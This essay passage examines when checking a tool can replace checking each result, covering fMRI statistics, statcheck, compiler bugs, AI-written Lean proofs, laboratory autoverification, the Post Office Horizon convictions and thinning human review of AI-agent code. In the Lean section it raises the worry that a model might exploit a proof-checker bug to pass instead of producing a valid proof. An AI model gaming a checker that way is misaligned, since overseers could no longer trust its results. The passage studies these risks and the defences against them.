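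Checking the tool can still save a lot of work. If 10,000 researchers each run 20 regressions, and checking one by hand takes a day, checking them all would take 200,000 days. One person can run the software on the reference datasets in an afternoon and publish the results for everyone. But the researchers' data may be harder than any of the reference datasets. NIST's *Linear Regression* warns that a package that passes every test may still fail on a user's own dataset, and offers only "some degree of assurance".

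### When the arithmetic is right and the assumptions are wrong

Researchers use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to record changes in blood oxygen in the brain while people do a task. Their software divides the brain into small cubes and looks for clusters of neighbouring cubes that seem to respond to the task. Some clusters appear by chance, so the software calculates how large one must be to count as a finding. If the method works, only 5% of analyses with no real effect should report a finding.

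*Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) tested three popular packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, on scans of people at rest. The researchers analysed the scans as if the people had been doing a task, so any activity the software found was a false alarm. They also compared random groups of healthy people, which should not have differed. An earlier version of the paper, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), describes 1,000 such analyses for each combination of settings. By 2016 the researchers had run three million in total.

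The false alarm rate depended heavily on how strong a cube's response had to be before the software included it in a cluster. Thomas Nichols, one of the researchers, wrote in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on his blog NISOx, that a lenient threshold gave rates of 50% or more. A threshold ten times stricter gave much lower rates, though they were almost always above 5%.

The researchers also found a programming error in AFNI, which got a lot of press attention. But *Reply to Cox et al. and Kessler et al* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2017) reports that in one test, fixing it only reduced the false alarm rate from 31.0% to 27.1%. The main problem was two assumptions about the scans. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) explains that the formulas assumed images were equally smooth throughout the brain, and that the similarity between points fell with distance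 along a bell curve. In real scans, distant points are more alike than the curve predicts, so large clusters appear by chance more often than the formulas allow for. Longley's kind of test compares a program with a careful calculation of the same formula, so it can't reveal a false assumption in the formula. The researchers revealed the problem by using real scans for which the right answer was known to be "no activity".

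The 2016 paper at first implied that the problem affected about 40,000 studies. Nichols regretted the number, and the researchers had the journal correct the passage. He estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the lenient threshold, and the 2018 paper lowered this to about 2,500 out of 23,000. Even the findings in those papers are not necessarily wrong, since a strong effect would survive a better analysis.

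Flandin and Friston (2017) replied in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that the method fails only with a lenient threshold, and that this was already well known. They were defending their own group's software, SPM, but the 2016 results largely support them about the threshold. Although specialists knew about this limit, other people ignored it. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that 121 of 270 later studies that looked for clusters still used a threshold more lenient than recommended. Most FSL users had kept the software's default.

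Researchers can also make mistakes when they copy correct results into a paper. The program statcheck looks for these mistakes in each published result. *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* describes how it extracts test statistics from an article, recalculates the p-value for each (the chance of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect), and compares it with the printed one. For example, if an article reports a z-statistic of 1.80 with "p < 0.05", statcheck flags a gross error, because the two-sided p-value is 0.072, which is not significant by the usual standard.

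In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) ran the program statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values. Half the papers that used significance tests contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight contained an error that could have changed the conclusion. Journals have since made statcheck part of peer review. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compared two journals that did so with two similar ones, and linked the program's use to a steep fall in inconsistencies. The journals chose to adopt it, so they may also have become stricter in other ways.

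This check takes almost no effort per article but misses many results. In one set of hand-coded articles, statcheck extracted 57.9% of the results, according to *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results*. It can also wrongly flag p-values that were properly adjusted for multiple tests. And it doesn't check whether a test suited the data, so it will pass a p-value that rests on a false assumption.

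### Did programmers ever read compiled code?

There is little evidence that programmers used to read the machine instructions a compiler produced and stopped as they learned to trust it, though people who compare coding agents with compilers often say so. In 1957, IBM released a compiler for FORTRAN, a language in which scientists could write something close to ordinary formulas. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, a report from that year by John Backus and his team, describes a user who took a one-day course and wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours. The compiler turned it into about 1,000 instructions. The first results were wrong, and he found his mistake by studying them and his own statements, without tracing the program's steps or printing out the computer's memory.

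So from the start, at least one programmer didn't read the compiled code. Backus's team chose the example to promote their compiler, and they would hardly have mentioned the lack of memory printouts if other programmers hadn't relied on them. But programmers used the printouts to find faults in programs that had already gone wrong, not to check every instruction before running a program.

The people who built the compiler did read its output. Backus recalled two decades later that they were often astonished by how it had rearranged a calculation, and that a specialist in the relevant part of the compiler had to explain why. He also cited a survey from April 1958, a year after the release, which found that over half of 26 computer sites used FORTRAN for most of their problems. Programmers across the profession therefore had little time to form a habit of reading compiled code and then drop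 it. The main thing they gave up was writing machine instructions themselves, which many had done before 1957.

Compilers still contain errors. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in compilers for the language C. They generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and looked for differences in the results, much as Maskelyne's comparers had done. Every compiler they tested sometimes turned a valid program into wrong instructions without warning.

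Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a deliberate version of this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A programmer changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. He then makes the compiler detect when it is compiling its own source code and add both changes to the new copy. After compiling this version once, he deletes the changes from the source. Anyone who then reads the source of the compiler or the login program will find nothing wrong, but every new copy of the compiler will still insert the password into the login program.

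One defence is to check the suspect compiler with a second one. David Wheeler showed that people can use the second compiler to build a fresh copy of the suspect compiler from its source, then have that copy compile the source again. If the result matches the suspect compiler exactly, the source accounts for everything in it. This works only if the second compiler doesn't contain the same trick.

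### A proof too long to read

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released it on 20 November 2026 with a four-page note but no conventional paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. At 150 lines an hour, the rate Fagan recommended for inspecting operating-system code, one team would need about 57 years of full-time work to read it.

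In a formal proof, software checks every step against the basic rules of logic. People used to write these proofs by hand. Hales (2026) says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that his formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack balls, took around 20 years of human work. Anthropic's AI took 11 days to write a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

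Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. If the kernel works correctly, a proof it accepts shows that the theorem, exactly as the code states it, follows from the axioms. This holds whether a mathematician or an AI wrote the proof, and even if no one understands it. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) confirmed that Alpöge's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on a large computer.

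People still had to make sure that Lean had proved the right statement. That statement says that any input where the Riemann zeta function equals zero has real part 1/2, unless the input is −2, −4, −6 and so on, or 1. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal version more than a year earlier in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025), so nobody could have tailored it to this proof. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Specialists had vetted Mathlib's statement, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, so people only had to understand the statement and the definitions behind it.

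A formal statement can be wrong in small ways. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A specialist would spot this quickly, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions behind a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

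A formal proof of a theorem also doesn't show that a written proof of it is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not match the argument in its paper. An AI that turns a written argument into Lean can repair or replace a faulty step. The theorem is still proved, but mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument have to check it themselves.

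Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a different bug in each program. The nanoda bug had been fixed a week earlier, but the version that accepted Kumar's proof predated the fix.

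Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) objected that independent checkers use a lot of memory, and its author knew of no case where one had caught an error that a kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura, who created Lean, reported that an AI specialising in security had found further bugs in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This answers part of the objection, although the bugs were found through a deliberate search, not in false proofs that someone had relied on.

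Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that independent checking had worked well for years, with very few serious bugs. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people worried that a model might exploit one instead of producing a valid proof. Breitner has not seen a model try this without being asked to. But testing a checker against accidental errors gives weaker evidence that it is reliable when whoever writes the proof could search for errors the checker misses.

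Lean's developers responded with checkers that come with their own proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's supervision. The compiler that turns con-leche into machine instructions could still have a bug, so Breitner had AI translate con-leche into a second language with a different compiler. The Riemann proof passed both versions. It also passed Lean's own kernel and several checkers by other people, so confidence in it doesn't depend on Claude having checked its own work.

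### What a sound tool check needs

Four conditions made it reasonable to test these tools instead of each result. A given version of a compiler or proof checker treats the same input in the same way, so a test it has passed is still evidence of how it will behave. A specification, such as a language standard or the rules of logic, defines what counts as an error. Many people use the same tool, so when one of them reports a fault, developers can fix it for everyone. Outsiders can also run the tests themselves. The brain-imaging packages met these conditions fairly well, but their specification included a false assumption about brains.

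Coding agents do badly on the first condition because the same request can produce different code each time, and companies often replace the model behind the agent. Testers can still estimate an agent's average error rate, as a factory does for a stable process, but an agent that gets a task right once may get it wrong on the next attempt.

Coding agents also usually lack a full specification. A programmer who asks for a page where customers can cancel an order may not say what should happen if the parcel has already left. The agent then has to choose, and its code can run without errors while doing something the company didn't want. A compiler never has to make that decision, because the programmer has already made it in the source code.

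Agents do have many users, but a fault in a model is harder to repair. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a small example of the July bug. The developer of an AI model can train it to make a certain mistake less often, but usually can't be sure that the training removed the mistake or changed nothing else. Public tests of coding agents exist too, though the answers may have been in a model's training data. Vendors of regression software have had little reason to build a program that stored Longley's coefficients, because it would be no use to anyone.

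Agents still resemble compilers in that both let people work at a higher level and can produce far more code than anyone could read. Defenders of the comparison can also point out that compilers earned trust even though they had bugs and most programmers didn't inspect their output. Their best example is the Riemann proof, where mathematicians accepted 17 million lines from an AI that meets few of the four conditions. But the mathematicians trusted the checkers, which meet all four. The example therefore supports leaving code unread when a reliable checker can test it against a complete specification, but not treating the agent itself as a compiler.

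Teams keep source code and can discard the compiled version, because compiling again will produce an equivalent program. When an agent writes the code, they keep its output, because repeating the request might produce a different program. Later changes build on that code, so a person or another agent has to understand it.

For some code, a team could write a complete specification and have a machine check it. A proof checker can confirm, for example, that a sorting program always returns items in order. But a program that always returns an empty list also meets that requirement, so the specification must add that the result contains exactly the items that went in. Someone has to notice the omission, just as someone had to notice the zero in Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody knows how to write such a specification for a request to make a page easier to use.

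## Rules that let unchecked results through in laboratories and courts

A laboratory can write rules for what makes a blood test result suspicious, even though no one can specify what a patient's result should be. Many clinical laboratories now let software release any result that breaks none of these rules, and their staff read only the rest. Criminal courts in England and Wales also dropped a check by formal rule. Until 2000, anyone using a computer's output as evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. Since then, courts have assumed that it was, unless there is evidence otherwise.

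### Releasing a blood test

To verify results by hand, a technician and then a clinical biochemist read each one. *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* lists the problems that can affect a result: clotted samples, samples labelled with the wrong patient's name, analysers out of calibration, and samples that staff have mixed up. As laboratories do more tests, biochemists spend a large part of their working hours on this reading.

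Autoverification is the automatic release of results that pass a set of programmed rules. Some rules concern the analyser. Laboratories regularly run control samples with known values, and if a control reading is off, the software holds back patients' results. It also holds a result when the analyser raises a warning, for example about burst red cells in the sample. Other rules set limits, so that a value suggesting immediate danger always goes to a person. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* describes a system that runs all the rules at once and sends any result that breaks one to a specialist, along with the name of the rule that stopped it.

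A delta check compares a result with the same patient's previous one, which can expose swapped samples. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* describes a delta check for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months. The laboratory held back any result that differed from the previous one by more than 8.5%, so that a person could review it. Under this rule, a rise of 0.6 is held back if the earlier result was 6.0 (a 10% change) but passes if it was 10.0 (a 6% change). A simpler rule that stopped any change of more than 0.5 would have caught both, but it would have held back 4.6% of results instead of 1.2%.

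Consistency rules compare a patient's results with one another. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* explains that a drug in the blood, or a fault in drawing up the sample, may distort a result without making it extreme. One of its rules compares antibodies with total protein minus albumin, the most abundant protein in blood. Antibodies are part of that remainder, so they can't exceed it. If a report gives total protein as 62 grams per litre, albumin as 48 and antibodies as 18, each figure is ordinary for a healthy adult, but they can't all be correct because only 14 grams per litre are left for the antibodies.

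About four results in five pass such rules. The HbA1c laboratory tried four versions of its system on 47,887 samples, and 78.8% to 83.7% passed. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* reports a pass rate of 78.86% for 83,699 blood-clotting samples. Each of the four clotting tests passed more than 90% of the time, but the overall rate is lower because a sample with several tests can fail on any of them. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* reports a pass rate of 77.8% after adjustments, and the median time to produce a result fell from 122 minutes to 89.

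Laboratories set up autoverification systems under published standards, including two guidelines from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, AUTO10-A and AUTO15. The 2012 edition of ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, required laboratories to validate the release criteria before using them, verify them again after any change that might affect them, and have a way to suspend automatic release quickly. The thyroid laboratory based its rules on 1.2 million results from five years, then tested them on 81,713 others.

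None of these figures shows whether more or fewer wrong results reached doctors once people stopped reading every result. In the HbA1c study, experienced staff evaluated the samples that the rules had held back. That can reveal needless holds, but not errors among the samples that passed. To estimate those errors, a laboratory would have to recheck a random selection of the results it had released.

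Automatic release could even reduce the number of wrong results that reach doctors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 results are wrong, and staff who read all 10,000 catch 60% of the errors, so 40 wrong results reach doctors. Now suppose the rules hold back 2,200 results for staff to read, including 90 of the wrong ones. The other 10 wrong results go straight to doctors. But errors now make up about 4% of what staff read instead of 1%, and people usually find errors more easily when errors are more common. If staff catch 70% of the 90, they miss 27, so 37 wrong results reach doctors in all, and staff read only about a fifth as many results as before. If they still catch only 60%, 46 wrong results reach doctors. A laboratory can't tell from its pass rate alone which of these has happened.

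Researchers are now replacing some fixed rules with ones learned from data. *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning* tries this on blood counts, where fixed rules can hold back sound results and miss subtle patterns. It cites an earlier biochemistry system that passed 89.6% of results, including very few that it should have stopped. It also cites research on more than 600,000 cases in which learned models detected misidentified samples much better than delta checks.

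When a fixed rule stops a result, the specialist can see why, which may not be possible with a learned model. If a laboratory trains its model on specialists' past decisions, it will also have fewer new decisions to train on once specialists no longer see most results.

### Section 69 and its repeal

The old rule in the courts was a legal form of tool check. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on a computer-produced document to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The party also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. Unless both conditions were met, the document could not be used as evidence.

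This check could be weak in practice. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a witness familiar with the computer could give the necessary proof without being a computer expert. A store detective's evidence about the shop's tills was enough in that case.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69. It argued that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or come from data entered incorrectly, which the section did little to address. It also argued that computers were becoming too complex to certify fully, and that someone relying on another organisation's printout might know nothing about the machine that produced it.

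Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999 without replacing it. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), courts have since 2000 presumed under common law that the computer was operating correctly at the relevant time. If a defendant can show that the software may not have been working correctly, the prosecution has to prove that it was.

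Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the Law Commission's conclusions were incorrect. The Commission's claim that errors are usually obvious was weak, because an accounting program that records a payment twice, or a spreadsheet with a faulty formula, can still give a plausible total.

### The Horizon prosecutions

From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should have. Suppose a branch holds £20,000, but Horizon has recorded one £5,000 cash delivery twice and so calculates that the branch should have £25,000. An auditor who counts the cash correctly will report that £5,000 is missing.

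The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters repay such shortfalls, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. In these cases it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. The Ministry of Justice says courts wrongly convicted hundreds of subpostmasters on false evidence from Horizon. In July 2025 Sir Wyn Williams's official inquiry put the number of people convicted across the UK at about 1,000. The benefits department separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

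A defendant could in theory rebut the presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence needed is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system. A subpostmaster might know that she had taken nothing and still have no idea which transaction was wrong. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, challenged Horizon at her trial in 2010 with the help of an expert witness. Her lawyers argued that the Post Office had not disclosed the data they needed. The trial went ahead, the jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. Many other subpostmasters pleaded guilty, some to false accounting in the hope of avoiding a theft conviction, so no jury examined the evidence against them.

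In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It found that the Post Office had known there were serious questions about Horizon's reliability but had failed to investigate them properly or disclose them to defendants. It upheld three other convictions, in which the prosecution's case had not depended on Horizon being reliable. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024.

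### How far the repeal was to blame

The presumption helped the Post Office, which could rely on Horizon's figures without first proving anything about the program, and campaigners for reform often present the scandal as a result of the repeal. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti said in February 2026 that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases. But prosecutors also had a separate duty to disclose material that might help the defence. If the Post Office had disclosed what it knew about Horizon's faults, defendants would have had the evidence they needed to rebut the presumption.

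Keeping section 69 might not have stopped the prosecutions. After *Shephard*, the Post Office could have satisfied it by calling a witness who was familiar with Horizon and believed that it worked. Even after the repeal, Fujitsu employees' witness statements in Horizon cases often included a standard paragraph, close to the wording of section 69, saying that the computer had been operating properly.

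An earlier Post Office program provides a rough test. In the 1990s, while section 69 was still in force, the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters over shortfalls shown by Capture, an accounting program that some branches ran on separate computers. Lord Beamish, who brought these cases to light, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the program had been wrong and that there were fewer than 30 such cases. He also complained that the Post Office was opposing the first one to reach the Court of Appeal, according to Parallel Parliament. In June an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026).

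If these convictions were wrong, faulty accounting software could send people to prison under the old law too. But they would not show how strictly the trial courts applied section 69, and strict application might have protected the defendants. The repeal therefore removed one occasion for a court to question Horizon, and it made defendants' lack of access to the system more damaging. But the old check could well have failed too, because the Post Office did not disclose faults and Fujitsu gave unfounded assurances.

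### Attempts to change the presumption

In a call for evidence that ran from January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked whether the presumption was still suitable and how difficult it was to rebut. The ministry proposed limiting any reform to software-generated evidence, such as the output of accounting programs and automated fraud detectors. The reform would not cover text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings.

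CILEX's *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025), a consultation response from the professional body for legal executives, predicted that lawyers would soon agree on what proof was needed if the presumption were removed. Academics at Probable Futures considered both section 69 and the presumption outdated, because police and prosecutors now use AI systems whose outputs are probabilities. Neither rule was designed for a system that can work as intended and still identify the wrong suspect. As of December 2025, the Ministry of Justice listed no response to the consultation on its page.

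Peers then tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed bringing section 69 back, and in March she proposed a more flexible scheme, under which courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied it was reliable. She withdrew both amendments. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, had left a meeting with the minister expecting her to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. According to Parallel Parliament, he also reported that the minister had described stricter requirements in France, Germany and India.

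The main objection to reform is that computer evidence is so widely used. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* quotes the government's argument in 2024 that reform could impede prosecutors because almost all criminal cases rely on such evidence to some extent. Kidron replied that if computer evidence is so common, the law can't leave it unexamined.

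The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) warn of potentially severe consequences if parties had to prove in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The committee approved a narrower draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. The draft was meant to promote compliance with existing law, including section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, which requires proof that information people supplied to a machine was accurate. That requirement covers a clerk's typing mistake but not a program error that records a correct amount twice.

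*The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, did not include even this draft, and the presumption of reliability remained in place. Questions about the conduct of the lawyers in the Horizon cases were also unresolved. Rose (2026) reported in *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* that the Horizon Compensation Advisory Board was worried that regulators might not have enough power to investigate the lawyers.

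### Why the laboratory rules are sounder

The laboratories tested their rules on their own past results before relying on them, and each system covered a known set of tests. The Law Commission consulted before it recommended repeal, but the presumption rested on a general belief about the errors computers make. It applied to every computer, including systems not yet built. The Post Office was still installing Horizon when Parliament passed the repeal.

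An odd laboratory result triggers a review without the patient having to suspect anything, but a defendant in court has to find the fault. Yet the Horizon cases had warning signs much like those autoverification uses. A sudden loss at a branch whose accounts had balanced for years resembles a failed delta check. Complaints about the same software from many unconnected branches should have prompted a review of the system. The Post Office was in a position to see that pattern, while each defendant knew mainly about her own branch.

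Laboratories keep testing their analysers with control samples after staff have stopped reading every result, although these samples can't show that a nurse put the wrong name on a tube. Courts have no comparable check, because nobody re-examines a random sample of convictions that rest on computer evidence, and a guilty plea ends a case without anyone testing the software. The Post Office could treat the growing number of convictions as evidence that its Horizon accounting software worked.

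A doctor who distrusts a blood result can order another test, usually at little cost, but a subpostmaster who wanted to dispute a supposed shortfall needed records held by the organisation that was prosecuting her, and often an expert to interpret them. The Post Office also had less reason to look for errors than a laboratory does, because it could recover the shortfall from her while she bore most of the harm from a mistake.

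Chakrabarti's March amendment would have worked a little like autoverification, since courts would accept unchallenged evidence and could examine the rest. But a defendant would usually still have to raise the challenge, and many who pleaded guilty over Horizon did not know what to challenge. A rule closer to the laboratories' would require prosecutors to disclose a system's known faults and error records before relying on its output, even if no one had objected. If the rule covered only evidence generated by software, as the ministry proposed, text messages and breathalyser readings could go before a court as they do now.

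## Code review when AI agents write most of the changes

Laboratories and courts stopped checking results because the rules changed. Many software teams still require a person other than the author to review each change. But coding agents have multiplied the changes that need review, and the number of reviewers has grown much more slowly.

### More changes, larger changes and longer queues

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that Meta's developers submitted 51% more changes a month than a year earlier. They attribute more than 80% of the increase to coding agents. The changes that people merged also contained 105.9% more lines on average. If both figures hold for the same developers, each now produces about three times as much code for colleagues to read (1.51 × 2.06 = 3.1). Some large groups had thousands of changes waiting, and the share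 reviewed within 24 hours was falling, though the paper doesn't say how far. Adams and colleagues work at Meta and use the backlog to justify RADAR, the company's automatic reviewer.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports similar growth at another company, a mid-sized software firm that supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the firm labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

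The table applies the shares that He and colleagues report to every 100 pull requests the firm used to have.

| | Share before | Share in 2026 | Number before | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Nobody reviewed it | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

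People at this firm reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but nine times as many went through without any human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. These figures suggest that reviewers had a roughly fixed amount of detailed feedback to give, and that most of the extra pull requests got a quick approval or only an automated review, though they don't prove that anyone was careless.

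Delays in the queue were also worse than the overall figures suggested. In 2025 the time taken by the slowest tenth of merged pull requests rose to at least 66 hours from start to finish, then fell in early 2026. For pull requests on which a person had commented, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the rush. More pull requests were going without detailed human review, partly because the firm had begun to approve some automatically, and this brought the overall figure down.

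Reviewers at the firm don't seem to have been more lenient with AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. So review probably declined more because of the amount of code than because reviewers trusted AI. The labelled pull requests may have differed in other ways, though.

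Faros AI, which sells products to engineering teams, has published larger datasets. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites its 2025 data on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, the average pull request was 154% larger, and reviews took 91% longer. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani quotes another Faros report in which the number of pull requests merged without any review was "up 31.3%". He finds this figure the hardest to dismiss because nobody had decided to stop reviewing.

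But the 31.3% could be a rise in either the share or the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed. If the share rose by 31.3% from, for example, 10%, it is now about 13%. If the number rose by 31.3% while the total number of pull requests nearly doubled, as it did in the 2025 data, a smaller share is going unreviewed than before.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

A reviewer with too much to read can also keep reviewing every change but look less closely. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Habituation at the Gate* by following the same people over about seven months of 2025. From public records of changes that coding agents had submitted to GitHub projects, they selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. These people wrote 11,429 reviews, a median of 17 each. On GitHub a reviewer can approve a change, request revisions or only comment, so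 an approval rate of 30% does not mean that reviewers turned down the other 70%.

The researchers first split each person's reviews into an early and a late half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early half to 36.8% in the late half. The approval rate rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and did not change for the rest.

They then put each person's reviews in order, divided them into tenths, and pooled everyone's first tenth, everyone's second tenth and so on. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. This is the same trend measured another way. Approvals average about 29% in the first five tenths and about 37% in the last five, close to the figures for the two halves. The gap between the first and last tenths is wider because it compares the two ends of the trend.

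Reviewers also left fewer comments on particular lines of code, with the average falling 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review, including time spent waiting for a reviewer, rose from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 hours in the late half. Yu and colleagues think reviewers had longer queues and spent less time reading, but could not measure reading time.

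A general increase in reviewers' leniency can't explain the rise in the approval rate for agents' changes. For comparison, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes in the same projects. In January 2025, the approval rate was 37.8% for human-written changes and 30.7% for agents' changes. By June, the rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents' changes.

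However, this comparison uses monthly averages and does not follow individuals. Only 728 of the 1,851 people who reviewed human-written changes had also reviewed agents' work. Developers may also have started giving simpler jobs to agents. The changes they still wrote themselves would then have been harder, and reviewers might have approved fewer of them for that reason.

Yu and colleagues interpret the results as habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they meet it. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether the agents' code improved, which matters because the agents' makers updated them during 2025. If 30% of the agents' changes deserved approval at first and 37% did later, a reviewer whose standards never changed would produce much the same approval rates as the study found. She would also write fewer comments, because she would find less to object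 to in better code.

The researchers reply that approvals rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date, whereas if better agents were the cause, approvals should have risen with the date. But each reviewer's experience also grows over time, so the two effects are hard to separate with so few reviews per person. The agents' changes stayed about the same size, so the rise can't be explained by smaller changes, though it could be explained by better ones. When the researchers looked at each agent separately, the rise was statistically clear only for GitHub's Copilot. To show that scrutiny had declined, they would have needed to know how many faulty changes reviewers approved early on and how many they approved later.

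### Counting the changes that nobody reviewed

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, drawn from the same public collection that Yu and colleagues used, had no review. This figure depends heavily on which projects are included. In projects that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, 29% of agent-written and 35% of human-written pull requests had no review.

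Many of the other reviews came only from AI. At least one person reviewed 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. But about a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written ones.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found a trend that seems to contradict habituation. In their sample of public projects, the share of merged agent-written pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. Developers may have let agents' code through at first and then started to review it as they would a colleague's. Reviewers could still have become less thorough, as Yu and colleagues suspect, even as teams reviewed a larger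 share of changes.

The answer also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues show that agents' work gets more independent review than human work if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. If the norm is meant to have a second person look at the code, the developer who requested it should count as the author.

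### What developers say they check

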